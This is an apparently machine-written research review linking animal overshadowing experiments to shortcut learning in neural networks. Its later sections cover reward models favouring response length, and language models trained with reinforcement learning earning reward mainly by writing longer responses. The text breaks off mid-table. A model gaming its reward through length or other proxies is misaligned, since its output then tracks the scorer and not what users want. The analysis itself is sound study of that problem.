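Holstege and colleagues' classifier could memorise exceptions because it saw the same examples repeatedly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prevented such memorisation by giving a small nonlinear network new examples at every step. The label depended on whether two input bits differed, so neither bit was informative alone. A third bit agreed with the label except in a small share $q$ of examples.

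The network learned the third bit first, and the stronger this shortcut became, the more it hindered learning of the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the inputs get longer, the network still follows the shortcut after as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule alone. Its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions.

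If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the outlook is better. In a simplified model of one hidden unit, the shortcut grows until the probability that the unit gives to the shortcut's answer is $1-q$, which is how often the shortcut is right. This is much like cue A climbing towards 80. The errors that remain then let the true rule grow at a rate of

$$R = 2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The true rule grows at a rate of about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and about 0.09 with 1%, so having a tenth as many exceptions slows its growth by a factor of a little over four.

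In simulations, the full network could also learn the true rule if exceptions were common enough. The shortcut weakened but did not disappear, whereas A eventually fell to zero in the linear example. Some hidden units specialised in the true rule and others kept the shortcut. This evidence is preliminary, since the simulations were small and the proof doesn't cover the full network, but it suggests that a network can perform well on the exceptions while still keeping the shortcut.

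### Is the losing cue unlearned or only unused?

An animal may respond weakly to an overshadowed cue because it learned little about the cue, or because it learned about the cue but something prevents it from responding. In the 1987 tone-and-light experiment, responding to the weak cue recovered after the stronger one was extinguished, which suggests the second explanation. Kaufman and Bolles had reported such a recovery in 1981, and Matzel and colleagues in 1985.

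Gershman describes similar recoveries after blocking and overexpectation. The opposite effect is called backward blocking. If an experimenter rewards two cues together and then rewards one of them alone, the animal responds less to the other. Recovery after extinction is not reliable, though. Peter Holland reported in 1999 that extinguishing the overshadowing cue produced no recovery in his experiments with rats.

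Even a reliable recovery wouldn't prove that the animal had learned about the weak cue all along. On Gershman's account, the animal revises its estimate of the weak cue only when the strong one stops predicting the outcome. Van Hamme and Wasserman's model also lets the strengths of absent cues change, without assuming that the animal tracks its uncertainty.

The linear unit can't produce recovery or backward blocking, because it follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule and so leaves absent features unchanged.

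However, researchers can examine a network's internal activity directly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took an image network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on versions of Waterbirds. They then tested it on birds against land, water and plain grey backgrounds. The table gives accuracy for whichever group of images the network classified least accurately, such as water birds on land.

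| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The usual test for overshadowing compares training on a cue in a compound with training on it alone. Here the results are 94.0% and 95.5%, respectively, so the background seems to have barely affected what the network learned about birds. Yet the same network got most of the hardest images wrong when the background didn't match the bird.

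These results are compatible because accuracy measures only which answer the network favours, not how strongly. For example, if the background contributes 83 towards an answer and the bird contributes 17, the network can classify every bird correctly with the background removed, yet follow the background whenever the two conflict. A rat's rate of lever pressing is graded, so it can show the difference between 17 and 100. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores for whole images were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background separately, which supports adding the two contributions in this way.

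### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a network is a linear unit whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new final layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, where blond men were rare, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually works.

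The Waterbirds result may be partly explained by the network's ability to recognise birds before it saw the dataset. A second experiment avoided this by training networks from scratch on joined images, similar to Shah and colleagues' pairs of digits and photographs. Each image had an easy digit in the upper half and a harder digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck in the lower half.

When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks followed the upper digit in every conflict for at least one group of images. A new classifier could still identify the harder digit or the clothing accurately from the network's last layer of features, but not the car or truck. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, it could identify all three almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone. Whether a network learns the feature it doesn't follow therefore depends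 on how redundant that feature is and how much harder it is than the one the network follows.

Last-layer retraining is a weaker test than recovery in animals, because the new layer learns from labelled examples that contain the weak cue, whereas the rats received no new training with it. Successful retraining shows that the earlier layers carry usable information about the feature, but not that the original network had linked this information to the label.

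Later work supports this reading. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why the method sometimes works even without a perfectly balanced set of examples. They found that the improvement came mainly from a better balance of groups in the new data. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the features of each class together and new data undoes the damage. When the new data had the same balance as the original training data, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. So the new layer relies less on the shortcut because the new data contains better evidence against it, just as cue A loses strength when it appears without reward.

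Retraining the last layer also leaves some of the shortcut in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds result and then tested the method on medical images of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant images without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered accuracy on benign images without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some units that the new layer used responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can't separate two features that the earlier layers have combined in one unit. Le and colleagues identified these units from maps of where each one was active, and they acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

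A failure to recover a feature is also hard to interpret. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one for classifying unfamiliar kinds of data, so a feature that seems to be missing from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly notes that if a trained network still fails when distracting inputs are hidden from it, a different final layer might recover the right information.

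Retraining the last layer also changes a network's reliance on some features more than others. Standard image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues used followed shape in only 21% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34%, whereas training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

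## Do animals, people and networks find the same cues easy?

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts which cues a learner will rely on, but whoever applies it has to supply the salience of each cue. If a light is more salient than a tone for one learner and less salient for another, the two will come to rely on different cues, even if both follow the rule and receive identical training. A ranking of cues from animals can therefore help predict a network's shortcuts only if the ranking also holds for networks.

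Vision is a good place to check this, because people, rats and networks can all learn from the same pictures.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. The 1,280 images covered 16 kinds of object and used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could recognise separately. The networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

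When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the networks, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. (These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither, since a good number of the images were hard for everyone.)

Networks may rely on texture because it predicted the label very well in ImageNet, rather than because it is easier for them to learn than shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. These networks had the right label among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. When the researchers repainted the whole collection in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the figure for the small-patch networks was only 10.0%.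 An ordinary network trained on the repainted photographs classified images mostly by shape.

Hermann and Lampinen, by contrast, made shape and texture equally predictive, and their networks represented shape more clearly. The two experiments used different images and measured different things, but together they suggest that the texture bias comes more from the photographs than from which cues these networks learn easily.

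The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the exact percentages are out of date. But researchers are still trying to make convolutional networks use shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) describes an attempt that changes the network's design.

### One pixel in 50,176

A more extreme experiment gave networks a cue that a person would be unlikely to notice. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, took 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels, and changed one pixel in each, choosing its position and colour according to the category. Two networks pre-trained on ImageNet learned to classify these images almost perfectly. But when the test images had a pixel belonging to another category, accuracy fell to chance or below. When the test images had no altered pixel, one network was close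 to chance and the other did somewhat better.

One network had already learned to classify the unaltered photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. But after further training on the same photographs with the pixel added, it was close to chance on photographs without the pixel.

Leaving the pixel out of some training images did help. When 90% of the images had it, the network classified about 70% of pixel-free test images correctly, compared with about 90% after training on unaltered photographs. The network couldn't use the pixel to classify the training images that lacked it, so it had to learn something else about them. Those images never contradicted the pixel in the way that an unrewarded trial contradicts a cue for food.

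In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to make photographs useless to anyone who trained a network on them without permission. For each category, they searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for the single pixel that would change the images most, and most consistently. A standard convolutional network trained on the altered images classified 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. The figures for a small vision transformer were 18.21% and 87.46%, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. When Wu and colleagues moved the pixels onto images from other categories, the convolutional network chose the category the pixel had marked in training 72.43% of the time.

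The objects in the photographs also identify the category, and networks can learn to recognise them, so predictivity alone doesn't explain why the networks largely ignored them. Wu and colleagues chose their pixels from the images alone, without training a network first, so their search was a small prediction of what networks would find easy, though they were looking for one very strong shortcut rather than ranking several.

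Neither experiment shows that people rank a pixel below shape. Malhotra and colleagues didn't test people, and their pixel was nearly invisible. Someone who can't see a cue hasn't chosen another cue over it, just as a person in the rats' painted maze wouldn't have rejected a smell too faint to notice.

Malhotra and colleagues did show that changing a network's senses can change which cue it uses, even when the learning rule stays the same. They replaced the network's first layer with fixed filters that respond to edges and bars, much like cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and trained the rest as usual on the photographs at their original size. Once the filters were coarse enough, changing or removing the pixel made practically no difference. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 95% to about 70%, perhaps partly because the new network also lost colour.

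### Cues that people can see but don't learn

A fairer comparison needs cues that people can see. In Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), *Feature blindness*, participants sorted made-up figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into five bars, whose arrangement formed its shape. Both the shape and a second cue indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training images for one second each and learned after every answer whether they were right.

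In one version, every training image contained both cues. In the other, every image contained the second cue but 20% lacked the shape. A statistical model with no initial bias would have learned both cues in either version. People learned the shape and nothing about the patch, the bar or the patch size, even when these were more reliable than shape. When tested on these cues without the shape, they were right 18% to 24% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The convolutional network, pre-trained on ImageNet, relied more on the second cue when both were equally predictive, and almost exclusively on it when it was the better predictor.

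The researchers also trained groups of ten people on each of the other cues without any consistent shape, for 500 trials.

| Cue | People's accuracy when trained without shape | People trained with shape as well |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% | About half relied on it |
| Average patch size | 52.4% | No better than guessing |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% | No better than guessing |
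| Colour and position of one patch | 17.5% | No better than guessing |

The network learned all four.

Training on single cues would have correctly warned a forecaster that people would ignore the bar and the patch in the compound. Patch size looks more like overshadowing, because people could learn it to some extent when there was no shape to learn about. (They also had more training in that case, so the comparison isn't quite clean.)

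Malhotra and colleagues suspect that limited memory explains the failures. To learn that a red bar marks a category, someone may have to hold five colours in mind and compare them with those in earlier images. A convolutional network has no comparable difficulty. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the failures, because people in a pilot study who had looked at a highlighted patch in one image could point to the same place in another, typically to within a quarter of the patch's width. It also didn't help to tell new participants which cue to use, show them examples, give them three seconds per image and pay them more. So a cue can be noticeable to people without being easy for them to learn about, although the word "salience" covers both properties.

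Whole-figure colour is the exception. When colour and shape were equally reliable, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape, and hardly anyone used both. Reynolds's two pigeons split the same way. When shape became less reliable, the number relying on it fell to seven, though groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

To see whether the right experience could give a network people's preferences, Malhotra and colleagues repeated the test with a network pre-trained on the repainted photographs that had made networks follow shape. It used shape more than before, but still switched to the other cue when that predicted the label better, even when only the last of its 50 layers could learn.

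The people and the network had different training. The network went through 2,000 images repeatedly until it stopped improving, while people had already spent a lifetime naming objects by shape. Malhotra and colleagues accept that much longer training might lead some people to switch to the more reliable cue. The earlier calculations make this plausible, since a faint but reliable cue needed many trials to get ahead. But people who showed no learning about a bar's colour after 500 trials without a competing shape would probably need something other than a few more trials.

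### What rats use to tell shapes apart

Perhaps networks resemble the animals on which psychologists developed the theory of salience, and people are the exception. Rats often use simpler visual cues than people do. Minini and Jeffery (2006), in *Do rats use shape to solve “shape discriminations”?*, trained rats to distinguish triangles from squares and found that they relied on brightness differences in the lower part of the image. They then used squares and rectangles of varying size and position, so that only the ratio of height to width predicted the reward. The rats eventually learned to use this ratio, but only when no other cue was available, and they remained bad at it.

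As with Shah and colleagues' slab features, failing to use a cue didn't mean that the learner was incapable of using it.

Zoccolan (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, similarly concludes from much older experiments that the demands of a task largely determine how sophisticated a rat's strategy is. In the 1930s, Karl Lashley found that most of his rats reacted to the lower or inner edge of a figure, yet they could also recognise figures that had changed in size. Isadore Krechevsky trained rats to choose between small squares arranged in rows and in columns. Afterwards, these rats preferred continuous stripes running in the direction they had learned. Rats that only had to tell rows or columns from an X made of fewer squares showed no such preference, and they could have solved that task by overall brightness alone. Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015),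 in *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, also report that the strategy depends on how alike the objects are.

The most systematic comparison is *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023). Schnell, Leemans and colleagues trained 11 rats and 45 people to choose between two objects, each a solid body with three small spheres attached. The correct object had a concave body and spheres in a straight line. They then rotated, resized, moved and relit the objects to make 287 new pairs. On most of the new trials they rewarded rats at random, so that the rats kept working without learning the answers. Rats chose correctly 62.29% of the time and people 94.34%.

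The difficulty of individual pairs is more informative than the averages. Rats' and people's performance had a correlation of only 0.18 across the pairs, while noise in the data would have limited it to about 0.60 even if both species had found exactly the same pairs difficult. The difference in brightness correlated at 0.39 with rats' performance and −0.12 with people's. Brightness can't fully explain the rats' performance, since they did better than chance even on some training pairs where the usual difference in brightness was reversed.

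Schnell and colleagues also used AlexNet, one of the networks from the texture experiment, to choose pairs of objects for testing. Some pairs were hard to distinguish using activity in the network's early layers but easy using activity in its late layers, and others were the reverse. Rats scored 56.47% on the first kind and 64.84% on the second, whereas people did better on the first. Across all the pairs, AlexNet's last layers best predicted which ones people found hard, while its middle layers best predicted which ones rats found hard. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, had found that low to middle layers were enough to account for rodents' performance in earlier experiments.

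AlexNet is still a poor model of a rat. Together, the 13 layers examined accounted for about 10% of the variation in rats' performance (a correlation of roughly 0.32), and brightness alone predicted performance better. AlexNet's match with people also does not mean that it uses the same cues. In the conflict images, it followed texture more often than shape, which people rarely did. Two learners can find the same pairs difficult for different reasons, so a correlation in difficulty cannot replace a test in which the cues conflict.

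### Simple rules come first for people and networks

People's and networks' results match much more closely when the experimenter removes differences in the information available to them. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort drawings of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two values for each, making eight bees. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Participants sorted the full set 48 times, with feedback. The researchers gave the same problems to small networks with 20 hidden units, coding each bee as three ones or zeros.

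Rubruck and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by how many single-feature changes alter its answer, on average, which is a version of the sensitivity measure that researchers use for transformers. Suppose a bee is good if it has at least two of three traits. Under that rule, an average of one and a half of the three possible changes to a bee alter the answer. A rule that uses only one of the traits, wing length, is simpler because only a change to the wings alters its answer, and it still classifies six of the eight possible bees correctly.

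Both people and networks learned first about the bees that every workable one-feature rule classified correctly, then about the others. The sensitivity of the rules they used also rose during training. The researchers could compute the networks' rules directly from their outputs, but had to use a statistical model to infer each person's rule from their choices.

After training, people judged bees with one feature hidden. Those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied on it more here, even though they had by then learned to do better than any simple rule. An early shortcut can still affect judgements after a learner has found the right answer for every training example. This evidence is thin because the analysis covered only 20 people and the researchers didn't run the same test on the networks.

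The agreement is also limited because both kinds of learner started with the same three features, already separated. The networks received wing length as a single number and never had to find the wings in a drawing. The comparison therefore covered only how complicated a rule each would build from those features. In the experiment with coloured bars, the rule was as simple as "red bar, category one", but the network learned it and people couldn't. People and networks may well both prefer simple rules but differ over which features are simple enough to build them from.

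Rats and people may differ in which rules they find easy to learn. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* describes an experiment in which people easily learned both a linear and a nonlinear rule for telling objects apart, but rats couldn't learn the nonlinear one.

### From lights and tones to text

A developer can't use a ranking of lights, tones and tastes to predict which features of a text a network will find easy. Those rankings depend on the intensity of the cue and the senses of the animal, whereas a language model receives tokens, which have no loudness or brightness. A feature such as politeness or length is usually spread over many tokens and has no obvious counterpart among the cues in a conditioning chamber. Even within one species, the rankings can reverse when the outcome changes from food to shock. If rats and people looking at the same pairs of objects barely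 agree on which are difficult, there is little reason to expect a ranking of sights and sounds for pigeons to apply to text.

Training a learner on each cue alone may carry over as a way to forecast what it will learn from both together. It worked for Shapiro and colleagues' pigeons, and a similar procedure worked for Marty and colleagues' networks. The results for the bar and the patch fit the same pattern in people. But in each case the researchers measured ease in the kind of learner they wanted to forecast, with the same outcome or labels. For a reward model, that means measuring ease in the language model from which its training starts, with preference labels, instead of borrowing a ranking from people or from an image network.

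People's preferences among cues also affect a reward model through its labels, which people often supply. If labelers readily notice headings but often miss a mistake in the fourth step of a calculation, their choices will tend to depend on the headings. Headings will then predict the label better than mistakes do, even if the network detects both equally easily. Research on human attention could help forecast this bias, although the developer could also find it by counting how often the preferred response in the labeled pairs is the one with headings.

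Relying on people's attention to decide which features to measure would be risky. A person checking the altered photographs by eye would probably have listed shape, colour and background as possible shortcuts and missed the pixel.

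## Why do reward models come to favour length?

A reward model might score longer responses higher for several reasons. If people choose the longer of two responses slightly more often, length predicts the label. Length may also be easy for a language model to represent, which would make it a salient cue, something like a loud tone in a conditioning chamber. Or the longer response may often be better because it contains more of what the reader wanted.

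By 2020, researchers had noticed that language models write longer responses after reinforcement learning, but they mostly dismissed this as an artefact of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced it mainly to the reward models. They trained reward models from the language model Llama-7B on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and it was given an extra instruction, such as a request for unhelpful output, when writing the rejected one.

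| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

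The correlations come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't merely reflect that some questions need longer answers. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT it hardly rose at all, so the language model had earned nearly all of its extra reward by writing more. (On Stack, responses were already close to the length limit before training, which left less to gain from length.)

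They then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone, with a score that peaked at a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models compared the trained models' responses with the original language model's. The model trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The models trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

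Training for length must have changed the content of the responses too, because the simulated annotators did not reliably prefer longer ones. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the content changed because their training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which made it hard to gain length by repetition. Without that penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD dropped to 53% and 51%.

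### A slight skew in the pairs

Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the smallest share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Ranking the datasets by that share would therefore have predicted the wrong order. The WebGPT model was also the least accurate of the three, so it may have learned little besides length. Even a modest dependence on length could then account for most of the variation in its scores, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to confirm this.

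To test whether the skew causes the preference, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. The correlation between score and length then fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. The skew was evidently necessary for the preference on these datasets, however easy length is to learn. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6% on WebGPT, which is barely better than guessing, and 61.9% on Stack. Some of that loss may be due to having less data.

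On RLCD, however, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model may have learned to recognise helpful content that longer responses happen to contain, in which case the correlation doesn't reflect reliance on length. The balancing may also have missed something. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how a skew can disappear from the overall count and still be there. They consider datasets in which one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, its predictivity is

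$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if 70% of the preferred responses and 50% of the rejected ones exceed 200 words, exceeding 200 words has a predictivity of 0.6. Suppose instead that the gap is 20 points in favour of long responses for mathematics questions and 20 points against them for casual ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall predictivity is 0.5, but a network that can tell the two kinds of question apart can still use length in both. RLCD resembles such a dataset, because two fixed ways of prompting produced the two responses in every pair. A hidden skew of this kind may explain the 0.62, but this is a guess that nobody could check from the overall count.

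Curci and colleagues studied a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but their formula describes only the data. They also say that drawing responses from many models should weaken such skews, except where a feature correlates with quality across the population of models. Length could easily be an exception, if stronger models tend to write longer answers.

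Singhal and colleagues also tried adding evidence against length. They paired responses that had lost their original comparison with winning responses to different questions, and labelled the losing responses as preferred because the others didn't answer the question. Winning responses tend to be longer, so the wrong answer in these pairs is slightly more likely to be the longer one. The correlation with length dropped to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would predict such a drop after trials in which a salient cue appears without the reward.

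### Is length easy to represent?

Length may be an easy cue for a reward model to learn. The model usually computes its score from its internal activity at the last token. If that activity reflects the token's position in the text, it contains the combined length of the prompt and response. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so when training subtracts one score from the other, the prompt's length cancels out and only the difference in response length remains. The network could use this difference without understanding either response. However, many current language models encode only the distances between tokens, so they still have to work out absolute position, and this argument doesn't establish how well they do it.

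The training records that Singhal and colleagues examined fit the idea that length is easy to learn, but don't establish it. For each training pair, they averaged the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses over training. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means that the model learned little about most pairs. Where the gap was large, the model had usually favoured the longer response, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response is preferred, has a disproportionate effect on training.

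However, they left out the first pass through the data to reduce noise. A salient cue should have its greatest advantage early, as the calculations for animals showed, so we can't tell from these records whether the reward model learned about length before anything else. And if "easy" means that the trained model is confident about a pair, we are again inferring salience from which cue the model ended up relying on.

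*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It applied a method from Fein and colleagues to five finished reward models. The method averages the difference in a model's last-layer activity between long and short responses to the same prompt, treats the result as the direction that represents length, and removes that direction. In all five models, the correlation between score and length moved closer to zero, in one case from 0.168 to 0.005. Finished reward models therefore carry length in a form that a simple linear operation can at least partly remove.

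Training on preferences may itself have made length easier to extract, just as a shortcut's measured availability rose with its predictivity in image networks. A forecast would therefore have to be based on how easily length can be extracted from the language model just before reward training. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Lamparth and colleagues measured this, so their results do not prove that ease of extraction contributed to the preference for length.

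### When the longer response is better

People also tend to favour longer responses outside these three datasets. Lamparth and colleagues report an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model choose the longer response in each pair. Its choices matched 57.1% of human votes in Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite several groups, including Hu and colleagues (2025), for the same tendency.

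People who tend to choose longer responses may be impressed by length itself, or they may want the information that longer responses usually contain. If they want information, padding a response shouldn't make them like it more, but cutting a useful example should make them like it less. A reward model that uses length as a proxy for information will correctly lower the score when the example is cut, but will wrongly raise it when padding is added.

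Bu and colleagues (2025) found prompts for which annotators favour the longer response. Lamparth and colleagues report that the failure rate on those prompts more than doubled when length bias was reduced by balancing the training pairs by length or by giving the reward model separate outputs for length and content. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy, which fits the loss Singhal and colleagues saw after balancing. These results mean that the best possible evaluator would rely on length more for some prompts than for others, so a single correlation can't show whether a reward model relies on it too much.

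Responses can get longer even without an evaluator trained on preferences. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for meeting a written list of criteria, and its responses got longer during training. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses to a prompt tended to meet more of them. Longer responses did not tend to meet more of the criteria that required something to be absent. An evaluator that mostly rewards including things will favour length whether or not length is easy to detect.

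### How a slight preference becomes a large change

Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify a reward model's slight preference for length, so a language model that doubles the length of its responses was not necessarily trained with a reward model that strongly favours length.

In the usual set-up, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the weight of the penalty given by $\beta$. The best policy, meaning the ideal end point of training, is

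$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that response lengths in the starting model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, that each extra token adds $w$ to the reward, and that nothing else about the reward is related to length. The average length at the end point is then higher by

$$\frac{w s^2}{\beta}$$

A reward model given only which of two WebGPT responses was longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one 0.23 points higher, since $\sigma(0.23)$ is about 0.557. Suppose it adds those 0.23 points for 40 extra tokens, the standard deviation of length $s$ is also 40 tokens, and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used. Training to the optimum would then raise the average length by 230 tokens, nearly six standard deviations, even though the reward model would give the longer of two responses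 40 tokens apart only a 55.7% chance of being the better one. This shows that a doubling in length is compatible with a weak preference, but the figure isn't a forecast, because real training stops well short of the optimum and real lengths don't follow a bell curve that far out.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this kind of magnification. In a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning about doubled the length of the language model's summaries. The longest stretch of text they shared with the original post, allowing for gaps, also doubled, although the preference data favoured copying only slightly.

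They had hoped that averaging several reward models would cancel out such errors. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five language models five times. The language models differed only in their random seed. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs, but two built on different language models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Summaries still grew longer under every reward model in an ensemble of five, and under their average. A preference that persists across seeds should be easier to predict than one that doesn't. Since all 25 learned from the same slightly skewed data, we can't tell whether the shared preference for length came from the data or from how easy length is to learn.

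Counting pairs would not have revealed another of their results. In a dataset of conversations with an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses with a list rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with the average of all five. Lists had no detectable advantage in the data as a whole, but they may have had one for some kinds of question, as in the example with mathematics and casual prompts. The reward models may instead have favoured something else that tends to accompany lists.

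Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a language model with a reward for factual consistency, and its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This makes sense because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source. So even a perfect measure of how easily a network detects length is not enough to predict whether longer or shorter responses will score higher. The forecaster also has to know what the training rewards, as with the pigeons, which followed the light when trained with food and the tone when trained with shock.

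### Newer reward models and attempts to correct them

The correlations from 2023 no longer describe the best reward models. Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions, then measured the correlation between score and length among responses to the same instruction. They repeated the measurement after removing the length direction, and after applying a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores.

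| Reward model | Uncorrected | Length direction removed | Length curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 |

All the uncorrected values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, and one is negative. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts and different language models to write the responses. Lamparth and colleagues attribute at least some of the drop to developers now selecting training data with length in mind. A forecast based on the older results, or only on how easy length is to learn, would have overestimated these newer models' length bias.

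The last column shows that correcting for length can leave reward models biased towards short responses. Subtracting the curve left all four newer reward models favouring shorter responses to the same prompt, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either shorter or longer ones before. This bias affects reinforcement learning and best-of-64 selection, which compare responses to the same prompt. It does not show up across all prompts together, where the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

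### What a length penalty does

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract points for every token. In the main experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was the Skywork Llama model from the table. They trained on general prompts for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to one prompt against each other. The reward was

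$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which require short free-form answers. For TriviaQA, the model also had to give the probability that its answer was right.

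| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
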